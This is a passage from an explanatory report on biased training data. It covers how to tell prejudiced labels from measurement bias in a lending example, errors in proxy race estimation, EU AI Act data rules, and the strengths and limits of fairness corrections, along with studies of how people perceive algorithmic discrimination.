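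The officer in the first history should pass all 100 files marked A and about 75 of those marked B. Under the bureau history, the two versions should get the same score, because any missing repayments are missing from both. The two versions should not differ under the poverty history either.

Collier ran this test on the St George's admissions program, and matched-CV audits of language models use the same idea. But the test has to be run on the person or system that produced the labels. A model trained on the bank's file could score the B version lower under all three histories, because group membership helps predict the label in each of them. The test would then show that the model uses group membership, but not how the gap arose.

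Officers who know about the test may score more fairly than usual, and the officer who produced the old labels may have left. The test also misses prejudice that entered before anyone scored the file. For example, the bureau's managers may have assumed that nobody in group B's neighbourhoods repaid, and so never collected records from lenders there. A stereotype would then have caused the gap, but a fair officer would still score the two versions equally.

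### Linked records, second instruments and experts

The bank could also link its file to records from other lenders or from landlords to look for repayments that the bureau missed. It should find missing repayments for about 50 of the 100 people in the follow-up sample under the bureau history, and for none of them under the other two.

Linking records often fails for people who move frequently or whose names have several spellings. If the search finds only 30 of the 50, the bank will estimate that the file missed 120 good borrowers rather than 200, and will wrongly treat the part of the gap due to the other 80 as real. The new records may also lack the relevant loans. When Blattner and Nelson added payday loans to their credit data, the accuracy gap did not shrink, which counted against missing payday loans as the explanation but left others open.

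A second instrument helps most when its errors are unrelated to the group. Arterial blood samples exposed the oximeters' error because the laboratory method doesn't depend on light passing through skin. Two oximeters of the same design could agree and both be wrong. Creditworthiness has no comparable independent test, so researchers have to use substitutes such as repayment of other debts.

In expert relabelling, specialists judge a sample of cases again without seeing the original labels. If they reread the files of 100 recorded failures in group B, they should identify about 50 good borrowers under the officer history and none under the bureau history. In the bureau history, they have only the same incomplete files to judge from.

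If experts share the original officer's stereotypes, their agreement with the labels proves little. Hiding group membership from them can reduce this risk, but it can also remove information they need. In a study by Sap and colleagues, crowdworkers who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call African American English offensive than those who weren't.

| Check on group B | Officer history | Bureau history | Poverty history |
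|---|---|---|---|
| Follow up 100 recorded failures | About 50 good borrowers | About 50 good borrowers | None |
| Have the officer score 100 good files as A and as B | About 25 fewer passes as B | No difference | No difference |
| Search other records for repayments missing from 100 failures' files | None | Found for about 50 people | None |
| Have experts reread 100 failures' files | About 50 good borrowers | None | None |

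No single check separates all three histories. The follow-up shows whether the gap is real, and any of the other checks can help show whether the officer or the bureau caused the error. The easiest first step is to ask who or what produced the label. If the column came directly from the bureau, an officer's prejudice can't have changed it.

### When auditors have to guess race

To compare groups, auditors need to know who belongs to each one. American law generally bars lenders from collecting applicants' race for loans other than mortgages, so auditors often guess it. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) examines how this guessing affects audit results.

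The usual method combines a person's surname with their address:

$$\text{chance of race }k=\frac{a_k b_k}{\sum_j a_j b_j}$$

Here *a<sub>k</sub>* is the share of people with that surname who belong to race *k*, and *b<sub>k</sub>* is the share of all people of race *k* who live in that area. The sum runs over all races. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are White, and the area has 0.2% of the state's Black residents and 0.1% of its White residents. The chance that someone there with that surname is Black is (0.6 × 0.2)/(0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1), or 75%. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This assumption fails when relatives live near one another.

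US regulators have used such guesses in cases over car loans, starting in 2013, when they ordered Ally Bank to pay $80 million. The cases led to a long dispute over whether the guesses were reliable enough. Similar methods now appear in Colorado's draft rules for insurers and in New York's guidance.

Xin and colleagues guessed the race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters in 100 postal areas from their first names, surnames and addresses, and assigned each voter to the most likely group. They could check the guesses because the state's voter register lists the race that voters reported alongside their names. They then linked each voter to the average car insurance premium for people of the same age and gender in the same area. The premiums were for a standard driver with a clean record and a 2017 Honda Accord.

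The guesses were correct for 81% of voters, by the paper's counts, but they misclassified nearly a third of Black voters as White. The table shows how much higher each group's average monthly premium was than White voters'.

| Method | Black voters | Hispanic voters | Asian voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race that voters reported | $2.66 | $3.55 | $2.04 |
| Guessed race, effect of mixing the groups only | $1.71 | $2.52 | $1.68 |
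| Guessed race, using each voter's assigned premium | $3.42 | $3.32 | $1.77 |

For the middle row, Xin and colleagues gave every voter the average premium of their reported group, then regrouped the voters by guessed race. About 22% of the people guessed to be Black were White, which lowered that group's average. About 11% of those guessed to be White were Black, which raised that group's average. With the reported White group's average set to zero, the guessed Black group averaged $2.08 and the guessed White group $0.37, a gap of $1.71.

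The guessed gap for Black voters was larger than the true one. If wrong guesses were unrelated to premiums, the bottom row would look much like the middle one. They are probably related because both the guesses and the premiums depend on where people live. The method tends to count White people in mostly Black areas as Black, and if premiums are high there, this raises the average for the guessed Black group. Some of the excess remained after the researchers accounted for age, gender and each area's income, poverty and unemployment; the gap was then $2.27 by guessed race and $1.74 by reported race.

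The voters' own premiums were not in the data, and race could affect the assigned premiums only through area, age and gender. Errors linked to address are therefore especially important here, and the inflation might be smaller for an outcome that depends less on where someone lives. Earlier studies that Xin and colleagues review found that guessed race overstated gaps in some mortgage data and understated them in other lending data, so an auditor can't assume that guessing race gives a cautious estimate of the gap.

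Guessed race is a proxy measure whose errors differ between groups, so the audit can also suffer from measurement bias. How much this affects the audit of the bank depends on which check the auditor uses. Suppose a fifth of the people in each guessed group really belong to the other one, and the errors are otherwise random. The recorded shares of good borrowers become 76% and 64%, so a gap of 20 percentage points shrinks to 12. An auditor who followed up 100 recorded failures in guessed group B would still find about 44 good borrowers, instead of 50, under the officer and bureau histories. Scoring the same file twice avoids the problem because the auditor chooses the group marker.

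Xin and colleagues recommend using guessed race to look for possible problems, not to prove discrimination. They also discuss asking people their race directly, where the law allows it, and having a trusted third party hold the information and run the comparison. Other researchers calculate the range of gaps consistent with the guesses rather than a single number.

### What the EU AI Act requires

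Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data behind "high-risk" systems. In the Act as adopted in 2024, these include systems for recruitment and credit scoring. Developers must examine their data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs affect its later inputs, as they do in predictive policing. They must then take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce the biases they identify.

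Several of the other requirements would help to separate the three histories. Developers' practices must cover where the data came from, why any personal data were originally collected, and how the data were labelled and cleaned, which would help the bank find out whether an officer or a bureau produced the labels. Developers must also state their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent", so the bank would have to say what it means by a good borrower. They must also look for gaps in the data, such as missing repayments.

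The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. An accurate record of group B's poverty could meet that standard, but the bank would still have to consider whether using it could lead to unlawful discrimination.

Article 10 doesn't prescribe any particular check, such as a follow-up sample or a second scoring. A developer who compared only the two groups' recorded rates would see the gap but wouldn't know whether prejudice bias or measurement bias had produced it.

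The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed who may use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias. A paragraph of Article 10 had given this permission to developers of high-risk systems. A new Article 4a replaces that paragraph and extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. They may use sensitive data only when it is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access, record their reasons and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

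European auditors may therefore be able to use people's reported ethnicity in some cases where American auditors have to guess. But Article 4a also forbids giving other parties the data or access to it, which could make it hard for a developer to send the data to an independent auditor.

Article 10 does not apply yet. The same amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the new dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council intended the permission in Article 4a to apply earlier, so that developers could check their data before the deadlines.

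Technical standards are meant to explain how developers can meet the requirements, and their delay was one reason for the postponement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that only one of the official standards for high-risk systems has appeared, on how organisations manage quality, and that the others are still in development.

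## Which corrections work for which bias

A developer who finds a fault in a dataset still has to work out how much harm it will do and how to repair it. To measure the harm, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025, *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*) added faults to existing datasets and trained models on the altered datasets.

### Adding faults on purpose

The researchers used seven datasets that are popular in fairness research, five of tabular records and two of medical images. They set aside a random part of each dataset for testing and left it unchanged. In the rest, they either removed some members of the disadvantaged group or changed some of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. The models did not receive group membership as an input. The researchers ran each experiment ten times and measured the gap in true positive rates (the advantaged group's rate minus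 the disadvantaged group's).

One of the datasets, Adult, comes from the 1994 US census, and its label is whether a person earned more than $50,000. The gap between men and women was 0.08, or 8 percentage points, before the researchers changed anything. Removing 20% of the women left it at 0.09, but flipping 20% of the women's favourable labels raised it to 0.21, as did removing every woman from the training data.

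| Dataset and comparison | No added fault | 20% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of favourable labels flipped | All favourable labels flipped | How well other features reveal the group (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by gender | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, by marital status | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Violent crime in US communities, by race | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
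| Chest X-rays, by gender | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Skin images, by skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| German loans, by age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS, reoffending by race | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Folktables, employment by race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

Flipped labels had little effect on the gap in the last two datasets, COMPAS and Folktables, possibly because their other features reveal little about a person's group. The final column shows how well a second model could guess the group from those features, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When these proxies are weak, a model trained on the wrong labels lowers scores for everyone, not just the disadvantaged group. In Folktables, the true positive rate for White people fell too. A small gap can therefore hide a good deal of harm,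 because qualified people in both groups lose out.

Ceccon and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting the features most closely linked to the group, one at a time. As they deleted more, the flipped labels widened the gap less, and this change was larger in Adult than in Folktables.

The small effect of removing people is more surprising, since developers often hear that they should collect more data on disadvantaged groups. A likely reason is that in most of these datasets the same features predict the label in much the same way for both groups, so a model can learn about one group from the other. This would not be true of an illness whose symptoms differ between women and men. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results to justify neglecting disadvantaged groups. They suggest that a small amount of good data on such a group is better used to test a model than to train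 it.

They also found that adding mislabelled members of a group to the training data can hurt that group. With 20% of favourable labels flipped, the gap by marital status in the Adult dataset was 0.13 smaller when the training data left out unmarried and divorced people. This is the only clear case, because most of the other differences were within the variation between runs. Leaving these people out also shrank the gap by 0.07 with no labels flipped, so the wrong labels explain only part of the effect.

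All these figures measure the effect of faults added to the data. Ceccon and colleagues' "unbiased" test sets are random samples of the original data, which may already have contained wrong labels. The COMPAS records of reoffending, for example, depend on arrests. The researchers also flipped labels at random, whereas a prejudiced official is likely to be harder on some members of a group than on others.

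### Detectors for three kinds of fault

The same researchers propose a measure for each fault that needs no outside data. For under-representation, it is the advantaged group's share of the dataset minus the disadvantaged group's. For proxy features, it is the AUC in the last column of the table. The measure for label bias compares how well a model sorts people with favourable labels from people with unfavourable ones:

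$$SD=\tfrac12\big[(\text{AUC}_{A>B}-\text{AUC}_{B>A})+(\text{AUC}_{A}-\text{AUC}_{B})\big]$$

AUC<sub>A>B</sub> is the chance that the model ranks a person from group A with a favourable label above a person from group B with an unfavourable one, and AUC<sub>B>A</sub> is the same with the groups swapped. The other two terms make the same comparison within each group. If the four values are 0.90, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.75, the first two differ by 0.20 and the last two by 0.10, so *SD* is the average of those differences, 0.15. Random wrong labels raise *SD* because they label some people in group B who look like good borrowers as bad ones, which makes group B harder to rank.

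In tests, each measure rose when the researchers added the matching fault and stayed fairly steady when they added a different one. The exception was COMPAS, where *SD* barely changed when they flipped labels.

These measures can prompt an investigation but can't replace one, because a real difference between groups can also raise *SD*. Ceccon and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to tell distorted data from accurate data about groups that differ, and they don't say how high a value is too high. The measures could also partly miss consistent prejudice. If an officer refused everyone in group B from one neighbourhood, a model could predict those refusals easily, and group B's labels would look easy to sort.

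### Fairness rules and wrong labels

Many developers try to correct bias by requiring a model to treat groups equally by some measure, such as the selection rate. They can usually check this only against the faulty data. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) asked which of these requirements a model would still meet if it were checked against accurate data.

In the first case, a lender's records mark some qualified members of the disadvantaged group, group B, as unqualified. Suppose 60 of 100 people in group B would repay, but 20 of those 60 are labeled unqualified. A model approves 48 of the 60 and 8 of the other 40.

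| Labels for group B | Approved among recorded good borrowers | Approved among recorded bad borrowers | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48 of 60 (80%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 56% |
| 20 good borrowers mislabelled at random | 32 of 40 (80%) | 24 of 60 (40%) | 56% |
| The 20 good borrowers with the lowest scores mislabelled | 40 of 40 (100%) | 16 of 60 (27%) | 56% |

Wrong labels can't distort the selection rate, which doesn't depend on labels. If the errors are random, they don't distort the true positive rate either, because the 40 people still marked as good are a fair sample of all 60. But the recorded false positive rate doubles, because the recorded bad borrowers now include 20 good ones, most of whom the model approves. A lender that equalises the recorded false positive rates has to be stricter with group B, which makes the true rates unequal.

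Liao and Naghizadeh consider a lender that sets a separate cutoff for each group, using data in which the same share of good borrowers is mislabelled at every score. They prove that equal selection rates and equal true positive rates still hold despite these errors, but equal false positive rates do not. Tests on the Adult dataset and the German loan dataset agreed with these results.

This seems to contradict Baumann and colleagues, who found that equalising true positive rates failed when labels were wrong, but the two studies assume different errors. In Baumann and colleagues' simulation, the error lowered everyone in the group by the same amount, so it changed the labels of people just above the cutoff, much as in the last row of the table. Only the strongest people were still marked as good, so the recorded true positive rate was too high. Before relying on this rule, a lender therefore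 needs to know how many good borrowers are mislabelled and which ones.

A fairness rule that still holds despite the label errors doesn't lead the lender to the decisions it would make with correct labels. Group B looks riskier than it is, and because the rule links the two groups' cutoffs, the lender becomes stricter with both groups and earns less. A rule can still be much better than none. In a test on American credit scores, a lender that only maximised profit would have excluded all Black applicants at fairly low rates of label error, and every fairness rule that Liao and Naghizadeh tested prevented this.

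If the records instead mark unqualified members of the advantaged group as qualified, the results for the two error rates swap. Equal false positive rates hold and equal true positive rates generally do not, because the borrowers recorded as good now include some who are unqualified.

### Fairness rules and wrong features

When the features are wrong instead of the labels, all three rules generally fail. Suppose ability has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 in both groups, but the old test scored everyone in group B 5 points too low. An employer that wants to select half of each group sets the cutoff at 100 for group A and 95 for group B. If it later switches to an accurate test with the same cutoffs, about 63% of group B will pass. The true and false positive rates will also be wrong, because the employer chose group B's cutoff for the old test's scores.

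The false positive rate would not change, however, if the test misread only qualified people, and Liao and Naghizadeh confirmed this in a simulation. Their result also assumes that the training data contains the faulty scores and that the model later judges people by correct ones. An employer that keeps using the faulty test with a cutoff of 95 will still select half of each group.

### Replacing or changing the labels

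The most direct remedy is to collect a better record. Hospitals can train their software on chronic conditions instead of medical costs, for example, or use oximeters that work equally well on all skin tones. Ceccon and colleagues advise developers to compare several possible labels before choosing one. If an official's judgement was at fault, independent experts can judge the cases again.

All of this costs money, so researchers have developed ways to change the labels without new evidence. In one, called massaging, a model ranks people by how likely they are to have a favourable label. The developer then changes the labels of the highest-ranked people with unfavourable labels in the disadvantaged group, and of the lowest-ranked people with favourable labels in the other group, until both groups have the same rate of favourable labels.

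The bank file labels 800 of 1,000 people in group A and 600 of 1,000 in group B as good borrowers. Massaging changes 100 labels in each group, so both end up with 700 people labelled as good borrowers. If a prejudiced officer caused the gap and each group really has 800 good borrowers, massaging mislabels 100 people in group A and leaves at least 100 wrong labels in group B. If the gap is real, all 200 changes are errors.

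### Giving some labels more weight

Another method leaves the labels alone but makes some examples count for more in training. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, analyse a version in which each favourable label in group B counts *Z* times:

$$Z=\frac{\text{good-to-bad ratio in group A}}{\text{good-to-bad ratio in group B}}=\frac{800/200}{600/400}\approx 2.67$$

Suppose 60% of the people in group B with a certain kind of file would repay, but the officer wrongly marked a quarter of those who would repay as bad. Only 45% then have a good label, so a model that accepts applicants with scores above 50% rejects people with this kind of file. With the weights, the 45 good labels in every 100 count as 120 against 55 bad ones. This raises the score to 69%, and the model accepts these applicants.

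Blum and Stangl prove that reweighting recovers the best decision rule if biased labelling is the only fault. They assume that the two groups really have the same share of qualified people, and that each person's chance of being qualified takes one of two values, one high and one low. Without the second assumption, the weights can raise scores too far. Suppose 40% of people with another kind of file would repay, but only 30% have a good label after the officer's errors. The weights raise their score to 53%, so the bank lends to them even though most will default.

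The method does more damage if the gap is real. The labels are then correct, but the weights still put anyone with more than about a 27% chance of repaying over the 50% threshold. That would hurt the bank and the borrowers who default.

Reweighting can also fail if some people are missing from the data. In an example from Blum and Stangl, a quarter of the borrowers in each group are good, and group B has 30 good borrowers and 90 bad ones. A loan officer marks 15 of group B's good borrowers as bad, and 60 of its bad borrowers never enter the dataset. The dataset then has 60 people from group B, 15 of them marked good, which is still a quarter. Because this matches group A's ratio, the weights are all 1 and reweighting corrects nothing, although half of group B's good borrowers have the wrong label.

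Equal true positive rates can still work in that situation. The lender looks for the most accurate rule on the faulty data that satisfies this requirement. Left alone, a model may find that rejecting everyone in group B gives the fewest errors on paper. If the true positive rates have to match, it would then have to reject everyone in group A too, which would cause many errors in data that are correct. When the labels are the only fault, Blum and Stangl's condition for success is

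$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)(1-2\nu)-\eta\big]>0$$

where *r* is group B's share of the population, *η* is how often even the best rule is wrong about a person, and *ν* is the share of group B's qualified people with the wrong label. With *η* at 0.2 and *ν* at 0.75, the left side is 0.2 if group B makes up a third of the population, so the method works. If group B makes up three-quarters, the result is −0.3, and the rule with the fewest errors on paper rejects everybody. The method therefore needs a large enough group with good data.

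*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends this result to any data distribution and any family of models, if the most accurate rule is fair on the true data. That condition may well fail when groups really differ in their ability to repay.

### Modelling the error

A bank that knows how its records go wrong can build that knowledge into training. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, do this with ProbLog, a programming language for rules that hold with a stated probability. A developer might write that an applicant gets a good mark if they can repay and no bias intervenes, and that bias intervenes for 25% of good borrowers in group B. For someone in group B, the chance of a good label is then

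$$P(\text{good label})=h(x)(1-m)+(1-h(x))\,k$$

*h*(*x*) is the model's estimate that the person really is a good borrower, *m* is the chance that a good borrower gets a bad label, and *k* is the chance that a bad borrower gets a good one. Training adjusts *h* until the left side fits the records, and the bank then uses only *h* to make decisions. In the group where 45% of applicants have a good label, *m* is 0.25 and *k* is 0, so *h* is 0.45/0.75 = 60%. This is the true figure, whereas reweighting gave 69%.

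The bank can't learn *m* from the same records, because an *h* of 45% with no errors would fit them just as well. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore take the error rate from outside knowledge or from a small sample that has both the faulty and the correct labels. In a simulation where the true error rate was 30%, small mistakes in the assumed rate made little difference.

The ProbLog4Fairness paper tested its method on the records of 856 students. In an earlier study, researchers had asked people to predict from these records which students would pass an exam, and had primed them to underrate the male students. The actual results were known, so the data had both biased and correct labels. Models trained on the biased predictions with ProbLog4Fairness forecast the real results better than models that used massaging, hid gender or equalised selection rates. The rival methods looked better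 when measured against the biased labels, so a developer without the real results could easily have picked the wrong one.

The method can also handle a mismeasured feature. For example, a lender might judge job stability by days worked in the past three years, which makes women who took maternity leave look less stable than they are. Suppose 30% of women recorded as unstable are really stable, and the model gives stable applicants a 90% chance of repaying and unstable ones 50%. The method then gives a woman recorded as unstable a 62% chance of repaying (0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 50%) instead of 50%.

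Adriaensen and colleagues also propose a version for historical bias, which scores people as they would have been in a world without past discrimination. Using this score is a moral choice rather than a correction of an error. If discrimination left someone too poor to repay, the score will overstate their chance of repaying in the actual world, so the lender will probably bear a cost.

### When hiding the group makes things worse

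The correction for maternity leave works only if the model's inputs include gender, but many developers delete group membership to prevent discrimination. If a feature is mismeasured, deleting this information can make the model both less fair and less accurate, as Baumann and colleagues found in their simulation of college admissions.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, found the same problem in real data. They predicted which of 77,836 American adults in a long-term cancer study would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. A family history raises the risk, but doctors tend to record it less reliably for Black patients, and some patients don't know theirs. In the study, 5.9% of Black participants and 8.4% of White participants reported a family history, although the Black participants had slightly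 more cancer.

A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants but made no detectable difference among Black participants. A model that isn't given a patient's race has to use one figure for everyone, and it treats the absence of a reported history as a sign of lower risk even where the record is poor.

| | Model without race | Model with race |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in odds from a reported family history, White participants | 26% | 80% |
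| Increase in odds from a reported family history, Black participants | 26% | 2% |
| Black participants' share of the half at highest predicted risk | 66.1% | 74.4% |

Black people made up 69.1% of the participants, so the model without race put too few of them in the high-risk half. Overall accuracy hardly changed (the AUC was 0.613 with race and 0.606 without it). A developer who looked only at the AUC might have thought race made no difference.

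Poor records probably don't fully explain these results. Race can also stand in for other things that affect risk, such as access to screening. The results held when Zink and colleagues accounted for education, income and insurance, but those are rough measures of the care someone receives.

Using race can also do serious harm. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a formula for kidney function that raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%, on the theory that they had more muscle. This made their kidneys look healthier than they were and delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. The formula used a fixed correction based on a guess about biology, whereas Zink and colleagues estimated from data how much a family history should count and checked the predictions against later cases of cancer. Their approach requires a trustworthy label. If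 doctors also missed more cancers in Black patients, a model that used race could learn to underestimate their risk, and Zink and colleagues warn that adjusting for race may not help when the label is biased.

When labels are biased, hiding group membership from the model is more promising, but only if the other features don't reveal it. In Ceccon and colleagues' experiments, the models trained on the Adult dataset didn't have gender as an input, and the gap still rose. A developer can also delete the strongest proxy features, but if some of the remaining features are mismeasured, the model loses information it needs to correct for the errors.

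### Testing uncertain cases

None of these methods shows whether applicants who were refused loans would have repaid them, so a lender may have to make some test loans to find out. In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) suggest doing this only for uncertain cases, where the model predicts neither a clear success nor a clear failure. In one version, the lender considers an applicant if the top of the range around their predicted chance of repaying is above the cutoff. With a cutoff of 70%, an applicant with a thin file and a prediction of 66%, give or take 8 points, could get a test loan, but someone with the same prediction, give or take 2 points, could not.

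Lee and colleagues simulated ten quarters of lending, using Baumann and colleagues' generator to add bias. They compared three ways of choosing applicants for test loans: at random, by predicted chance of repaying, and by whether the range around the prediction included the cutoff. The three performed much alike. A fourth method made no test loans and did better on fairness without reducing profit when the labels were biased. It trained the model to maximise

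$$\sum_t \Big[D_t\big(Y_t g-(1-Y_t)l\big)+(1-D_t)\big(p_t g-(1-p_t)l\big)\Big]$$

For each applicant *t*, *D* is close to 1 if the bank lends and close to 0 if it refuses, and *Y* is 1 if the person repays. *g* is the gain from a good loan, *l* is the loss from a bad one, and *p* is the model's predicted chance of repayment. The first part covers loans the bank made, and the second covers what it would expect from the people it refused.

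I have doubts about that result. The second part of the total depends on the model's own predictions, so the model can increase the total during training by predicting higher repayment for refused applicants, whether or not they would repay. This pushes it towards leniency, which is right if bias has made the labels too harsh, but a real bank would not know in advance whether they are. The simulation is therefore weak evidence for this method. It also doesn't show that test loans make lending fairer, although they do give the bank repayment outcomes it can't get any other way.

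Test loans carry legal risks too. Two people with nearly identical files may get different decisions by chance, and Lee and colleagues warn that this could breach anti-discrimination law in some places. Random decisions would be even harder to defend in criminal justice or employment. Learning from random decisions can also be slow. In an earlier simulation by Kilbertus and colleagues, policies with some randomness did not overtake fixed ones until the fiftieth round of decisions.

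### Language models

Stereotypes in text need different remedies because there may be no labels to correct. Developers can add counterfactual data, which are copies of training examples with the group changed. If a text mentions a nurse and "her" patients, they add the same text with "his" so that the job no longer predicts the pronoun.

Counterfactual copies are less effective against biased decisions. Suppose recruiters invited 50% of men and 30% of equally qualified women, and the developer adds a copy of every CV with the name changed to one of the other gender but the decision unchanged. CVs with male and female names now both have an invitation rate of 40%. But CVs that mention a women's football team still have a rate of 30% with either kind of name, so the model can learn the penalty from those words. The copies don't help with measurement bias, because a test score that is too low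 stays too low when the name changes.

Developers can also train a finished model further, for example by rewarding answers that human raters consider fair. But the model may improve only on what the raters can see, which would explain the dialect prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found. Training can also overcorrect, as Gao and colleagues suspect it did in hiring. Developers can also suppress the model's internal representation of race, as Karvonen and Marks did. This hides race thoroughly, so it would presumably also stop a model from adjusting for records that are less reliable for one race.

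### Remedies by type of bias

| Fault in the data | Remedies that can help | Remedies that can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced labels | New judgements by independent experts; modelling the error, if its rate is known; equal true positive rates, if the errors are random among qualified people | Equal false positive rates; adding more examples labelled by the same people |
| Stereotypes in text or pictures | Counterfactual copies; further training, with tests for indirect cues such as dialect | Training only against open insults, which can hide the bias |
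| Label that measures the wrong thing | A label closer to the construct | Predicting the same label more accurately |
| Feature mismeasured for one group | A better instrument; letting the model use group membership, if the labels are sound | Hiding group membership; a fixed correction based on a guess |
| Outcomes missing for refused people | Test decisions in uncertain cases, where the law allows them | Treating every refused person as a failure |
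| Under-representation | More examples with correct labels | More examples with wrong labels |
| Recorded inequality | Changing the decision rule or offering extra help | Massaging or reweighting the labels as if the gap were an error |

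## Whether biased data erodes trust

A common argument for repairing biased data is that people lose trust in systems that discriminate. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) lists lost trust in institutions among the effects of risk profiling on marginalised communities, though its summary gives no measurements. For biased data to have this effect, people must notice the bias, judge it unfair, and trust the system less or stop using it. Experiments have tested each step and found that people often don't notice the bias.

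### Noticing the bias

Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether lay people can spot a racial skew in training data. For *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), they built 12 versions of a prototype that classified facial expressions and ran three experiments with 769 people in total. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes what the participants saw. In the first experiment, the happy faces in the training data were mostly White and the sad ones mostly Black. The second left out some racial groups, for example by showing only White faces. The third combined these versions with their opposites and a version in which race and emotion were unrelated. It had equal numbers of Black and White participants.

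The researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally, and most reported no bias. They generally noticed it only when they saw the system's results, such as correct answers for White faces and wrong ones for Black faces. In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than White participants to notice the skew in the training data, though often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

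That question tests more than whether people noticed the pattern, because someone could see that all the sad faces were Black without realising that software would learn to connect the two. Either way, showing people the training data did little to warn them.

Bias is harder to notice outside a laboratory, because a person usually sees only the decision about themselves. In the lending example with 20 wrong labels, the bank refuses 56 people in group B. If it had approved that group's good borrowers at the same rate as group A's, 12 of the 56 would have got a loan, but none of the 56 can tell whether they are among the 12. To find the bias, someone has to compare many decisions, or run the same application twice as Collier did at St George's. Penn State reports that coaching people on how to write prompts for an image generator made them more aware of bias, although they also found the experience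 more frustrating.

### Anger at a machine and at a person

People who know about discrimination may still be less angry if a machine did it. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested this in eight studies with a story based on Amazon's hiring tool. In the second study, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because its first round of screening gave them lower ratings. Some read that a human resources specialist did the screening, and others that an algorithm did. All the participants then answered questions on a scale from 0 to 100.

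| Average rating | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage at the discrimination | 61 | 73 |
| Belief that prejudice motivated it | 59 | 75 |
| Belief that it was intentional | 54 | 75 |

The gap in outrage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much prejudice people saw behind the decisions. This suggests that a person's discrimination provokes more anger because people suspect a bad motive. The gap wasn't statistically significant among the first 240 participants, so the team registered a plan to recruit more. Five further studies of discrimination by race, age or gender found the same pattern, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

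Ignorance about AI doesn't seem to explain the gap either. Among 155 workers at Norwegian technology firms, it was widest for those who said they knew the most about AI.

The result is less clear when the question is about the company. In another of Bigman and colleagues' studies, before people read about any discrimination, they were more outraged at a company that screened CVs with an algorithm (24 out of 100) than at one that used a person (11). Afterwards the figures were 65 and 60, not a significant difference. Outrage rose less for the company with the algorithm but ended at least as high. The final level probably matters more than the rise to a company worried about its reputation.

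One direct challenge comes from *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022). Across four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a person who had done the same thing. The short conference abstract doesn't explain the reversal.

Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, asked 2,483 people in the Netherlands about responsibility for discrimination. Participants held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by staff. They held a body more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself than if it had got it from outside.

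These findings may all be compatible, since people can be less upset by an act and still expect an institution to answer for it. But Bigman and colleagues also found that people were less willing to hold a company legally liable when its algorithm discriminated, which is harder to reconcile with the Dutch result. People may expect more of a government than of a private employer. The Dutch participants had also lived through a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made them less forgiving.

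### Trust after biased results

In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) measured trust after showing people a biased system. They told 430 participants that a website could read emotions from faces, and showed them a sample of its training pictures with labels that were either all correct or half wrong. Some participants then saw the system's answers for two Black and two White faces. The unbiased version got all four right, while the biased version got only the two White faces right.

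The table shows the researchers' estimates of how competent and reliable people thought the system was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| How credible people found the training data | No results shown | Biased results | Unbiased results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.37 | 3.53 | 4.61 |
| Medium | 4.87 | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| High | 5.62 | 3.66 | 5.75 |

Among people who found the data credible, trust was about two points lower if they had seen biased results than if they had seen none. People who already doubted the data had little trust to begin with, so biased results could not lower it much.

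However, the biased system was also less accurate, getting half the faces wrong while the unbiased one got none wrong. Chen and Sundar didn't test a system that made one mistake on a Black face and one on a White face, so they can't separate reactions to bias from reactions to poor accuracy.

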